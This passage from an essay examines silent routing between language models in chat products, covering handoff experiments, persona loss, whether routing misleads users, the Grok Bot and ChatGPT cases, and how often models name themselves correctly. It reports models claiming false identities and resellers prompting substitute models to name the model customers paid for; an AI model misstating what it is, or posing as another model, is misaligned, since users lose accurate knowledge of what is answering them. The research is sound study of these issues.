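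Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that different models contain similar characters. The most important direction ran from ordinary assistant roles, such as teacher and librarian, to fantastical ones, such as ghost and demon, and the three models arranged the roles along it in nearly the same way. A and B may therefore both have a "helpful assistant" at about the same position along this direction.

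### Measuring the effect of a handoff

Khraishi and colleagues tested how well one model finishes a conversation that another began. They used nine models from several companies, among them three versions of GPT-5. Model A wrote every reply except the last, and model B wrote the last one. For each conversation *e*, they compared B's score *s* with the score it got when it had written all the replies itself:

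δ(*e*) = *s*(A then B, *e*) − *s*(B throughout, *e*).

The switch effect is the average of δ over 200 conversations. If B succeeds in 60 per cent of the conversations it wrote alone and 68 per cent of those A began, the effect is +8 percentage points. Both scores come from the same final model on the same task, so the comparison isolates the effect of the earlier replies.

They ran this for every ordered pair of models on two tests. CoQA asks ten questions about a short passage and scores the last answer by how much its wording overlaps with a correct answer. Multi-IF adds instructions over three turns, for example about length or required words, and the model succeeds only if it follows all of them. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 16 of the 72 pairs of different models showed an effect on CoQA, and 18 did on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four on each test.

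On Multi-IF, the effects of a handoff ranged from about −8 to +13 points. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, gained 13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nearly 8 points when GPT-5-nano had written them. GPT-5-nano may have gained partly because a strong model is more likely to have followed the early instructions.

The three GPT-5 models are the closest to the situation in ChatGPT, where a single company makes all the models behind the router.

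| Earlier turns | Last turn | Effect on CoQA (points) | Effect on Multi-IF (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | +1.3 | +9.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | +0.7 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano | +1.1 | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | +0.4 | +5.1 |

Khraishi and colleagues attribute the tiny effects on CoQA to conventions that the GPT-5 models share. But the same models show large effects on Multi-IF, at least when a stronger model hands over to a weaker one. So a company can't infer from one kind of task that its models are interchangeable, even if they belong to the same family.

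The CoQA results also bear on whether apparent beliefs survive a handoff. B could reread the passage at any time, but Khraishi and colleagues found signs that it sometimes stuck to A's earlier answers instead of checking them. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 4.5 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano. If B repeats A's mistake about who did what in a story, the assistant has kept an apparent belief across the change of model, as Keeling and Street would expect, but B has missed the right answer.

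Earlier replies also have such effects without a handoff. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes an experiment that replayed the same user messages but replaced the assistant's earlier replies with neutral text. Scores rose by about 0.07 whether the replacement text was short or as long as the original, so a shorter transcript can't be the whole explanation. Models are influenced by any reply in the assistant's turns, whoever wrote it.

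### How style passes from one model to the next

Neither of Khraishi's tests measures whether B sounds like A. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) tested this more directly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol answered the first four messages of a conversation, and a different model took over from the fifth. A small model had written the later user messages in advance, so they were the same whichever model was answering. A classifier trained to tell 11 models apart then estimated the probability that the original model had written the fifth reply.

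The handoff raised this estimate by 6.52 logits on average, compared with replies that the second model gave in a conversation of its own. A rise of that size multiplies the odds by nearly 680. For example, if the classifier's odds that Claude wrote a reply were 1 to 1,000, they would rise to about 680 to 1,000, a probability of 40 per cent. This is a large shift, but a classifier can detect patterns in wording that a human reader would miss, so the result doesn't show that users would mistake one model for the other.

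The second model might have been picking up Claude's opinions or copying its phrases. To find out which, Tian changed the earlier replies and kept the fifth message the same. When another model restated the replies in its own words, the shift shrank by 2.73 or 4.33 logits, depending on which model did the restating. When the rewriting imitated a third model's style, the continuation moved 1.96 logits towards that third model. This is the best evidence that style causes the shift, because the rewriting was meant to change the style but not the content.

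Two people checked a sample of the rewritten replies and found that between 6 and 18 per cent had lost something important. Under a stricter rule that excluded short rewrites, the pull towards the third model was smaller but still 1.14 logits. Copying explains little, since only 1.3 per cent of the eight-token sequences in DeepSeek's replies also occurred in the earlier text. Formatting, such as headings and bullet points, matters more. It accounted for 63 per cent of the shift when a smaller model from the same company took over, and 23 per cent for the open models that Tian ran locally.

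The shift was still 6.24 logits six turns after the handoff, and some of it remained when the user moved on to an unrelated task. In the sample conversation, model A might therefore pick up a little of B's manner in turn 5 from B's single reply. This is only a guess, because Tian didn't test a handoff back to the original model.

Models differ greatly in how far they adapt. After taking over from an open model, Claude Sonnet moved 3.98 logits towards that model's style, while GPT-6.1 Sol moved only 0.21. The open models moved 6.8 to 12.9. A company's large model may keep its own manner after a handoff, which would fit the complaints in 2025 that ChatGPT's tone had changed mid-conversation, but Tian's experiment didn't include the models ChatGPT was using then.

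### Working habits and the cost of taking over

Models also take on each other's ways of working. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web search. The agents shopped, planned trips or looked things up over several linked sessions, and a second model took over between sessions. For any measurable habit, such as the number of words in a search query, let *v*(X) be the average for the first model working alone, *v*(Y) the average for the second model working alone, and *v*(X→Y) the average for the second model after it has taken over. The shift is

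π = (*v*(X→Y) − *v*(Y)) / (*v*(X) − *v*(Y)).

A π of 0 means the second model kept its own habit, and a π of 1 means it adopted the first model's. If the first model typically writes eight-word queries and the second typically writes four-word queries, but the second writes seven-word queries after the handoff, then π = (7 − 4)/(8 − 4) = 0.75.

In the shopping task, the larger of two Qwen models normally mentioned its budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one. After taking over from the smaller model, it did both about as rarely as the smaller model had. The smaller model became more careful after taking over from the larger one. These differences are in conduct, not just wording, so they are closer to character in the ordinary sense than anything in Tian's study. But the agents passed on their written reasoning as well as their actions. When Choi and colleagues removed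 the reasoning or replaced the record with a summary, the second model took on fewer of the first model's habits. A chat product that passes on only the visible replies may therefore show a weaker effect.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured the effects of such an inheritance. They gave coding agents 500 real software problems and switched models partway through. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They tested seven switching points, both from the weaker model to the stronger and from the stronger to the weaker. The second model always inherited the edited files. It also received either the full record of the first model's work, a summary by one of the two models, or neither. The study included 58,000 runs, counting those in which one model worked alone.

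| Handoff | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Handoff with full record | Handoff with files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Opus to Haiku | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

The figures are the share of problems solved. They cover only the problems that lasted long enough for a switch, which is why the results for one model alone differ between rows.

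A stronger model that took over with the full record made up less than half of the gap between the two models. Handing over from Claude Haiku to Claude Opus this way cost $1.61 per problem, against $0.72 for Opus alone. Starting again with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's attempt. Stronger models did better without the weaker model's record, but weaker models benefited from seeing the stronger model's.

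When the second model received only the files, it also received a short message that "a previous agent" had worked on the task. It received no such message with the full record, so some of the stronger models' improvement may come from knowing that the work wasn't their own. Ganz and colleagues didn't test the full record with such a message added, and they ran each problem only once per condition.

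Chat is more like another of the tests, in which the user reveals the requirements bit by bit, than like fixing software. In that test, a stronger Claude model that took over made up 86 per cent of the gap, probably because only the last model to answer sees the whole request. Taking over from a weaker model is therefore much less of a handicap in some conversations than in others.

### When the instructions change and the model doesn't

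A character can also lapse while the model stays the same. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automated status checks, Paul replied to an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. Repeating the checks failed to reproduce the problem in 46 attempts. The cause was a software fault that left Paul's description out of the system prompt when a session resumed, although the description had been included when the session began and the transcript remained complete.

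Fraile Navarro then deliberately varied whether the description was present. When it was present at every turn, none of 20 sessions showed a failure. Without it, 37 of 40 did, and a single automated check was enough to cause one. Restoring the description at the next human message corrected the failure in all 10 sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it. But when the description was lost after a conversation with a person, rather than after an automated check, the agent kept speaking as Paul in all 20 sessions.

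Some failures were hard to see because the agent returned to normal conversation after the user contradicted it. Of 18 agents that recovered this way, only one still spoke as Paul when asked who was there, compared with all 17 in a control group that had kept the description. Fraile Navarro refined the scoring after the coders disagreed, but the original scoring gave similar results, with 0 of 18 and 15 of 17 speaking as Paul. Models' statements about themselves are also weak evidence of what they are.

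The study involved one model and one kind of software, so it isn't direct evidence about handoffs. But it shows that neither the same weights nor the full transcript is enough to preserve a character. The system prompt matters too, and a routed product may use a different one for each model. If gpt-5-chat-safety was GPT-5 Instant with new instructions, which the evidence from 2025 leaves possible, users could have met a different character even though the weights were the same. A company that gives A and B the same detailed description of the assistant makes the character more likely to persist when the model changes.

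### Similar manner and different judgement

Most of these experiments measure how much of A's style, habits or approach shows up in B's work. None measures whether B shares A's values, and a similar manner is poor evidence that it does. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of a helpful assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. It still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers have pushed much deeper into the character doesn't, even though both can sound like Voldemort.

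In turn 4, Model B could likewise copy A's short paragraphs, gentle humour and favourite phrases but still make different decisions. It might give a crisis line number where A would have offered sympathy and gone back to the letter. Tian's classifier could still score the two replies as similar, because it was trained to identify who wrote a text rather than to evaluate the advice.

Whether the same character should answer after a handoff depends on the reason for routing. When a router sends a hard question to a stronger model, the company usually wants the same character with more ability, so close continuity would be a success. A safety router switches from model A to model B because B handles certain messages differently. The switch serves its purpose only if B keeps its own judgement, even if it adopts A's style, so the character changes in the respect that led the company to switch.

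A person can joke about a cover letter and turn serious when a friend mentions not sleeping, so a change of tone in turn 4 needn't mean a change of character. But a router's classifier makes mistakes, and if it sends a joke about being "dead tired" to B, the reply becomes grave for a reason that has little to do with what the user meant. After a few such replies, a user would predict the assistant better by guessing what triggers the classifier than by thinking about what a single considerate character would want.

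We also don't know how much of its own judgement B would keep. In the coding experiments, strong models did worse when they inherited a weaker model's full record, and in the shopping experiments a careful model became less careful. None of these studies tested whether a model chosen for its caution becomes less cautious after reading forty replies by a more permissive one. A company that tests B only in conversations B handled from the start could therefore overestimate how well B will respond in turn 4.

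## What can be misrepresented if there is no single assistant

The people who complained about ChatGPT's routing in September 2025 thought OpenAI had misled them about what was answering. But if Birch is right, no single interlocutor was ever answering, with or without a router. A company could turn this into a defence:

1. To misrepresent a thing's identity, there must be such a thing.
2. A conversation whose messages go to several models contains no single assistant.
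3. So a company that routes messages can't misrepresent the assistant's identity.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it concerns only the assistant's identity. To show that silent routing misleads nobody, the company would also have to show that users can't be wrong about anything else, and they can. A subscriber who thought GPT-4o had written a reply that came from GPT-5 was wrong about two models, both of which exist.

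### A false picture of one speaker

Premise 1 is true of some mistakes. Nobody can mistake a man for his twin unless there are twins. But people can also be wrong about how many things there are. Let W(*x*, *t*) mean that *x* wrote the reply in turn *t*. The sample conversation fits this description:

for every *t* there is an *x* such that W(*x*, *t*).

Some model wrote each reply. A column of replies under one name suggests something stronger:

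there is an *x* such that, for every *t*, W(*x*, *t*).

The stronger statement requires one writer for all six turns. If *x* stands for a model, the weaker statement is true and the stronger one is false, because model A wrote five of the replies and model B wrote the other. A user who believes the stronger statement has a false picture of the conversation because it had no single writer.

Birch also assumes that people can be mistaken about something that doesn't exist when he uses the phrase "persisting interlocutor illusion". According to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, he expects this illusion to lead millions of users to wrongly attribute consciousness to AI systems. If premise 1 ruled out all such mistakes, the illusion would be impossible.

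If a company conveys that "the same assistant is still answering" in a routed conversation, the user would have a false belief about how many models had written the replies, even if there is no single assistant. A defender of premise 1 might still argue that the company hadn't stated a falsehood, citing P. F. Strawson's reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell held that "The present king of France is bald" is false because France has no king. Strawson replied that the sentence is neither true nor false because it fails to pick anyone out. On his view, "the same assistant is still answering" might also be neither true nor false. But the lack of a single assistant wouldn't excuse misleading the user, just as the lack of a ferry wouldn't excuse selling tickets for it.

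People can have an illusion without being deceived. Those who see characters in an animation of moving triangles have no grounds for complaint against the animator. A company bears more responsibility for users' belief in a single assistant if it designs the product in a way that encourages the belief, knows that users rely on it, and could easily correct it.

### When several people write under one name

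Human writers have shared names too. The best-known case in mathematics is Nicolas Bourbaki, a name that a group of mostly French mathematicians adopted in the 1930s while planning a treatise on analysis. They also invented a life for him. The Conversation's *Nicolas Bourbaki* mentions wedding announcements for a daughter, a baptismal certificate, and a family tree that included a man Napoleon had raised as his own son. In 1948 the group applied in Bourbaki's name to join the American Mathematical Society, which rejected the application.

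Some professional mathematicians believed for a time that Bourbaki was a real person. When Ralph Boas, an editor of the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, explained that the name was a pseudonym, his publisher received an angry letter from "Bourbaki". According to MacTutor's *Bourbaki*, an article in an online history of mathematics, the writer objected that Boas had questioned Bourbaki's right to exist. The writer also suggested that "Boas" was a pseudonym for the journal's editors.

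Nicolas Bourbaki did not exist, so the group had no identity of his to misstate. The certificate and the letters still led readers to believe he existed, which is the kind of false belief that premise 1 seems to rule out.

Several people still write under the name Nicolas Bourbaki, but it misleads hardly anyone today because readers know it belongs to a group. The group keeps its membership secret to emphasise that the work is collective, though it doesn't enforce the secrecy strictly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Inside the Secret Math Society Known Simply as Nicolas Bourbaki*. Readers can check a proof without knowing which member drafted it.

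Bourbaki's name also stands for a group that has accepted every line published under it, even though no Nicolas Bourbaki exists. When a member has written a draft, the others read it aloud together and suggest changes, and they repeat this until everyone agrees to publish, which can take more than a decade. A typical chat router has no such step, so model B never approves what model A wrote in turns 1 to 3.

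People have more reason to care who is writing to them in a conversation than who wrote a textbook. Suppose three employees of a shop answer customers' messages as "Emma". This doesn't harm a customer who wants to know where a parcel is, as long as the employees keep accurate notes. It's different for a customer who has told Emma about a bereavement and been promised a special arrangement. If that customer asks, "Are you the person I spoke to yesterday?" and a different employee says yes, the answer is false even though there is no Emma, because the customer was asking about the human being who wrote the messages.

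A shared name is most likely to mislead people when they don't know it is shared and are relying on something only one writer could give them. The user in turn 6 of the sample conversation may be in this position. They know the assistant is software but may not know that two models have been answering, and they have a first-person promise to rely on.

### If something does last through the conversation

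Premise 2 is false if one of the candidates from earlier sections is the assistant and survives the handoff. The consequences depend on which candidate it is.

On Chalmers's view, the thread is the interlocutor and continues through all six turns, so a company that presents one continuing assistant is telling the truth. But the user can infer from this only that each model has received the earlier text, not that model B would give the same advice as model A or refuse the same requests. A company could still misrepresent a thread's identity, for example by starting a new conversation from a two-line summary and presenting it as the old one.

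If the assistant is a character, whether it has survived the switch to model B depends on how B behaves. The company would have to test B's behavior before it could honestly suggest that nothing had changed. That suggestion is especially doubtful when a safety router makes the switch, since the company chose B to answer differently.

The routed system is present in every turn, whatever model B is like, and would arguably still be present if the company replaced both models overnight. This makes it very easy to say truthfully that the same assistant is answering, but the statement is nearly useless to someone who wants to know what to expect from the next reply.

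A company that wants to defend silent routing would therefore do better to reject the sceptical argument that there is no single assistant, because that argument makes users' impression of one false. It would be much more sensible to claim that the routed system is the assistant, which makes the impression correct and lets the company say that users have been talking to its product all along. Users could still be wrong about which model wrote a reply and how well that model could do the job.

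### Three claims an interface can convey

A chat product seldom says in a sentence who is answering. It conveys this through the model menu, the name and picture beside each reply, the word "I" and the description of what a subscription includes. These can convey at least three different claims:

- a particular model wrote this reply (the provenance claim);
- the individual that answered before is still answering (the sameness claim);
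- the character and abilities that the user had before, or paid for, are still on offer (the character claim).

The provenance claim is true or false whichever theory of minds and persons is right. In the sample conversation, model B wrote the reply in turn 4, and Chalmers, Birch, and Beckmann and Butlin would all agree. An accurate answer may have to name more than one model if, say, one drafted a reply and another checked it. It may also need a qualification, such as that gpt-5-chat-safety was an existing model with new instructions, if that is what it was. These details don't depend on a theory of minds either, because they are facts about what ran on the company's servers.

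Which model answered a message is a fact even when users can't find it out. In *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a subscriber to Antigravity, a coding tool from Google, suspected that the options labelled "Claude" were something else. Complete server records would settle whether the subscriber was right, whatever anyone thinks Claude is.

The sameness claim is much harder to judge. Chalmers would accept it for turn 4, and Beckmann and Butlin would reject it if there are minds involved. A company would go beyond what anyone has shown if it stated the claim as a simple fact, or if it announced that the old assistant had gone and a new one had arrived. However, an interface can make more specific suggestions that are false on all these views, for example that the same network has processed the whole conversation, with its internal states intact, when there has been a handoff.

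The character claim is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure parts of it. A company can test whether the second model solves as many problems as the first, refuses the same requests and writes in a similar way. It may find that the claim is only partly true, for example because the second model writes in almost the same way but is worse at mathematics.

An assistant can correctly name the model that wrote a reply and still misrepresent that model's character. For example, the label "GPT-4o" would still be accurate if a hidden instruction had made the model more guarded.

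### Five cases

The three claims come apart in practice. The table shows how each fares when the product gives no notice beyond what the case describes.

| Case | Which model wrote the reply | Same individual still answering | Same character and abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly labelled Auto mode | Withheld | Barely suggested | Hard to judge without knowing the models |
| Chosen model overridden | Misstated, if the menu still shows the chosen model | Suggested, and disputed | May well be false |
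| Switch during distress | Withheld or misstated | Strongly suggested, and disputed | Partly false by design |
| Smaller model at a usage limit | Withheld or misstated | Suggested, but seldom important | False for harder tasks |
| Rival company's model | Withheld, under a name that suggests the company's own | Suggested, and disputed | Unknown for any given request |

A company that offers an Auto mode, as Cursor does in its coding tool, tells users that it will choose the model for them. When a user asked which models Auto included, a member of staff replied in *Which Models used in Auto mode?* that Cursor didn't share the list. Users who wanted to avoid Grok models couldn't exclude them from Auto and had to pick a model by hand. Cursor withholds which model is answering but doesn't misstate it, and users who object can choose a model themselves.

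The character claim is less secure, because Cursor says Auto selects the "premium model best fit for the immediate task". That is a promise about quality that users can't easily check without knowing which models are in the pool.

Overriding a selected model is more serious, since the interface has already named one. When ChatGPT's menu showed GPT-4o but GPT-5 wrote the reply, a user with no other information had good reason to believe that GPT-4o had written it. People expect to get the model they select unless someone tells them otherwise, even though OpenAI could argue that the menu only records their request. A "Used GPT-5" note under the reply corrects the mistake for users who see it, but their choice has still been overruled.

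A company can also override a user's choice of model without hiding it. In *Sloppy Cursor GROK 4.5*, a Cursor subscriber complained that the tool had moved them from Claude Sonnet 5 to Grok 4.5, which they found slow and careless. Staff explained that a promotion had made Grok the default for new chats, even for people who had been using Sonnet, and called this a known bug. The subscriber knew which model was running but was annoyed because they hadn't asked for it.

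The sameness claim is likely to matter most when a user is in distress. The user in turn 4 may be relying on the sense that something has been listening since the start. If model A keeps B's promise in turn 5, the user may be no worse off. But a user who notices a colder tone might conclude that the assistant they had been confiding in now disapproves of them, when the tone actually changed because a classifier gave the message a high score and a different model answered.

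Such harm doesn't require the user to think the assistant is conscious. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* argues that stopping people from inferring consciousness isn't enough, because the illusion of a lasting interlocutor can do damage by itself. Someone can know they are confiding in a machine and still be hurt when it seems to withdraw.

It may sometimes be right not to mention a switch between models in the middle of a crisis, if a notice would distract from a phone number that could save someone's life. But this justifies only a delay. The impression that the assistant hasn't changed would still be false, and the company would need another reason not to disclose the switch afterwards.

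Switching to a smaller model at a usage limit mostly affects the assistant's abilities. Most people checking a spreadsheet don't care whether the same individual is still there, but they do care if the new model makes more mistakes. The mistakes can be hard to notice because, as Tian found, a model that takes over tends to pick up the style of the earlier replies. The text may then suggest more continuity in ability than there is. Users may also misjudge the cause of a switch. The subscriber with the unwanted Grok model linked the switch to having used up an allowance, while staff attributed it to the promotion.

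Grok Bot, an app for running AI agents, stops when the weekly allowance runs out for users on older Cursor plans who have turned off extra paid usage, and resumes when the allowance resets, according to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*. Stopping is inconvenient in the middle of a job, but it prevents users from mistaking a weaker model's work for a stronger one's.

### Claude behind Grok Bot

Grok Bot is also the best-documented case of routing to a rival. It belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and trains its own Grok models. On 7 October 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would use the best model for each task, even a rival's, and named Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as an example. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reported that Grok Bot would no longer run only on SpaceX's own models. Musk didn't say which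 tasks would go to which model.

Grok Bot had been using Claude for at least a month, and users learned this from what looked like a billing error. Around the start of September, several people complained in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a thread on Cursor's forum, that the app, which uses Cursor accounts, seemed to be spending their Cursor credits. Their usage records listed two models that they hadn't selected, claude-opus-5-thinking-low and a version of Grok 4.6. A staff member explained that Grok Bot picks these models on the server. One user suspected that Claude was running helper agents, so the records don't prove that it wrote the replies people read, only that it did some of the work.

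On 8 October, an article on a Korean news site, *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명* (송, 2026), went further than Musk had and reported an employee's statement that every Bot ran on Opus 5.5. The employee may have been right about that week, but the company's documents don't support the statement as a lasting description, because they describe a mixture of models that can change over time, with no fixed set of suppliers.

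The documents were also inconsistent about what users could see. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), an audit by a language model, compared them on 10 October. According to Cursor's help article, Grok Bot doesn't show the underlying model, but according to xAI's *Grok Bot security* page, usage analytics do. A copy of the security page from later that month still included the statement about analytics. By its last update on 23 November, the page matched the help article.

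| | Security page in October 2026 | Company documents in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Show the model that served each request, including after a failure | Show only "Grok Bot usage" |
| Price | Depends on the model that answered | Using Opus 5.5 doesn't change the price per token |
| A team's list of approved models | Honoured by default, but without a guarantee | Doesn't apply to Grok Bot |

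If the November documents are accurate, a user who repeated the September investigation would no longer find Claude's name. xAI's October page described analytics that showed which model served each request, so the company evidently had a record of this. A lack of information is therefore unlikely to be why it doesn't show the model now.

xAI does disclose the general practice. Its documents say that Grok Bot may use a model from another company, that the choice can differ from one request to the next, and that users can't steer a request towards or away from a particular model. Someone who has read this knows not to assume that Grok wrote a given reply. Most users presumably haven't read it, and the name points the other way. Shoppers may not expect a supermarket to bake its own-brand biscuits, but "Grok" is also the name of the models that xAI trains. The name "Grok Bot" therefore suggests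 a provenance that "Copilot" or "Assistant" would not.

The sameness claim is unusual here because a "Bot" in xAI's sense is closer to a configured role than to a model or a thread. Each Bot has its own name, picture and label, which the user can edit, according to xAI's *Settings and notifications*. It also keeps its own conversations, preferences and summaries of past work. If a Bot called Nora handles a user's invoices with Grok on Monday and Claude on Tuesday, it is still the same Bot in the app. Users can also share a copy of a Bot, which includes its configuration but not its conversation history.

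Nora's character and abilities may change depending on which model answers. The companies behind Claude and Grok train their models differently and set different rules, so one model might refuse a task that the other would do. Or Claude might do the task better, as Musk's reason for using it implies. Users then don't know whose model did the good work, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for Grok or for Claude directly.

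When another company supplies the model, provenance also matters because it determines which company processes the conversation. xAI says that its model suppliers don't normally keep prompts or replies, but that they may run their own safety checks and store flagged material for investigation. A law firm whose contracts restrict where it can send clients' documents needs to know which suppliers are involved, whether or not any AI system has a mind.

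In *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, Cursor's staff explain that when Grok Bot starts a separate coding agent, users can tell Grok Bot which model the agent should use, and Grok Bot will pass the request on. Users can't choose the model for Grok Bot itself, so someone could request Claude for the coding agent and never learn which model delegated the task.

### The product's name and Turley's comparison

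Many users may take the assistant's name to mean the product. Someone who says "I asked ChatGPT" probably has no view about models, and The Decoder reported that most ChatGPT users never explore the different ones. For these users, a switch between two suitable models needn't create a false belief about where the replies come from. They could still be misled about the assistant's abilities, if the new model is much worse, or about the promise in turn 4, if no later model carries it out.

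The defence that ChatGPT wrote every reply is much weaker for people who had picked GPT-4o from the menu. They were using a model name, supplied by OpenAI, to choose between parts of the product, and the defence doesn't address whether they got the part they chose.

Turley defended safety routing by comparing it to what ChatGPT already did with harder questions. In the statement that Willison reproduced, he added that OpenAI's goal was always to give answers "aligned with our Model Spec", the company's document on how its models should behave. In effect, he argued that even if the models differ, they are all held to one set of standards, so a user gets an assistant with the same character, which is what OpenAI thinks important.

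The comparison has considerable merit. Both kinds of routing pick a model for each message, both can be temporary, and hardly anyone had objected in principle to getting a stronger model for a difficult math problem. If silent switching always misrepresented the assistant, routing by difficulty would have misrepresented it too, and the critics would have to explain why they had tolerated that.

They have two fairly good answers. GPT-4o users had gone out of their way to choose their model, unlike people who left ChatGPT on automatic and let OpenAI choose. Turley also wrote of switching "from the default model", which doesn't obviously describe a model that subscribers had to find in a settings menu.

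Safety routing also differs in its purpose. Sending a hard question to a stronger model serves the user's own aim of getting a correct answer. With safety routing, OpenAI decides that the conversation needs a different kind of reply, and the user may disagree. OpenAI may well be right, especially in an emergency. But someone who chose GPT-4o for how it differed from the other models will find little comfort in knowing that they were all supposed to meet the same standards.

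Turley didn't use the sceptical argument, and it would have fitted badly with his promise that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. He evidently thought that question had a right answer.

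## Whether asking the assistant reveals which model answered

In the statement Willison reproduced, Turley promised that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". That would help the user in turn 6 only if the model that received the question could name itself correctly and was the model the user wanted to know about. Models often get their names wrong unless the company supplies them. In the sample conversation, even a correct answer would name the model that received the question, not the one that answered the turn the user was asking about.

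### Where a model's answer about itself comes from

When a user asks a language model what it is, the model produces a likely continuation of the text, as it does for any other question. It can draw on its training, the system prompt and earlier messages in the conversation, but it can't look up the name of the file that holds its weights.

A model can learn its correct name in training if the developer includes examples of it introducing itself. It can also learn a wrong name, because the training text contains a lot about older and more famous models. Developers often choose the name only after training, as a participant points out in the OpenAI forum thread *When i ask GPT-5 what’s your model it says GPT-4o, why?*. One user there asked GPT-5's chat model what it was through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which bypasses the chat product, and the model answered GPT-4-turbo. When another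 user added a one-sentence system prompt that mentioned GPT-5, the model answered GPT-5.

A model's training and its system prompt can conflict about which model it is. In *Selecting Claude 3.5 or 3.7/thinking but actually getting Claude 3*, a Cursor user reported that Claude models named themselves correctly at first but called themselves Claude 3 Sonnet a few messages later. One quoted its system prompt, which named Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then contrasted this with what it "knew" from training. The user suspected that Cursor was running an older model, which is possible, but Claude 3.7 could have written the same replies.

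A model that doesn't know its name might still recognise itself by its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested for this by comparing models' predictions about themselves with their own behaviour and with other models' behaviour. If a model had special knowledge of itself, its predictions should have matched its own behaviour best. On the test where the predictions were most accurate overall, they matched other models' behaviour about as well as the model's own.

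### How often models name themselves correctly

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their APIs.

| Answer | Replies out of 250 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model | 20 | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 32 | 12.8% |
| Only the right company or family | 109 | 43.6% |
| Another model from the same company | 26 | 10.4% |
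| A model from another company | 63 | 25.2% |

All 20 exact answers came from Gemini 3.7 Flash and MiniMax M3, which were right every time. Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 in all ten replies, and DeepSeek V4 Flash called itself GPT-4o mini in all ten, so getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't show that it's correct. The most common kind of answer gave the right company or family. When a router chooses among one company's models, that answer fits all of them, so it doesn't reveal which one replied.

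Tian simulated a reseller that secretly hands a conversation to a cheaper model, and tested whether identity questions would reveal the switch. DeepSeek identified itself as ChatGPT in 64 per cent of fresh conversations, so a wrong name doesn't prove that a substitution has taken place. The right name doesn't rule one out either, because every substitute gave the name of the model the customer was paying for when Tian added a system prompt of the kind a reseller might use.

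*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) also shows the influence of the system prompt, though the study had a different purpose. The researchers gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two model names after each. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude in 90 per cent of its answers. Through the API the figure was 51 per cent, about what chance would give. The researchers suspected that the API version lacked a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. The figure rose to 91 per cent when they added one line saying that GPT-4o was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.4 per cent when the line said it was Claude.

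Besides testing word choice, Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash directly, "Which version of Claude are you?" Both answered Claude 2.0. The question was leading, and both models are now old.

Some newer models do better. Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models, hiding questions about identity in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks. The rate of directly claiming a false identity ranged from almost zero for GPT-5.4 nano to 82 per cent of conversations for MiniMax M2.5. Between successive versions, it fell from 61 to 11 per cent for Kimi and from 74 to 14 per cent for Qwen. Krishna and Jain expected models to handle direct questions adequately, which seems too optimistic given Yan and colleagues' results. But MiniMax's later M3 was one of the two models that always named themselves correctly in Yan and colleagues' test, so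 developers can probably fix the problem.

### How ChatGPT could keep the promise

OpenAI writes ChatGPT's system prompt and can put the right model name in it. In *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, Zei33 published what appears to be the prompt from 27 September 2025, around the day of Turley's statement. OpenAI has not confirmed this user's copy. It includes the instruction "If you are asked what model you are, you should say GPT-5", and tells the model to keep to that answer even if the user argues otherwise.

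If the copy is genuine, a GPT-4o user whose message went to a GPT-5 model with this prompt could have asked in that message which model was answering and received a correct answer. But "GPT-5" would be correct for both the ordinary GPT-5 Instant and gpt-5-chat-safety, so the user still couldn't have told whether the message had been routed for safety.

An answer of this kind only repeats what the product put in the prompt, so it is wrong if the product fills in the model that the user selected when the router picked another. That mistake may explain a case in spring 2026 in which subscribers selected GPT-5.5 Thinking and got replies marked GPT-5.4. One of the users in *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* asked the model what it was in at least 20 messages. It always named the model the user had selected, even when the website's label showed the other one. The Android app showed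 5.5 for a message that the website marked 5.4.

Either GPT-5.4 was answering with a prompt that called it 5.5, or GPT-5.5 was answering and the website's label was wrong. The model's answer couldn't show which, because it would have been the same in both cases. The subscriber who started the thread, a translator, thought the style had changed overnight. The problem disappeared after about two weeks, and OpenAI's staff didn't explain it in the thread.

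### A question asked one turn too late

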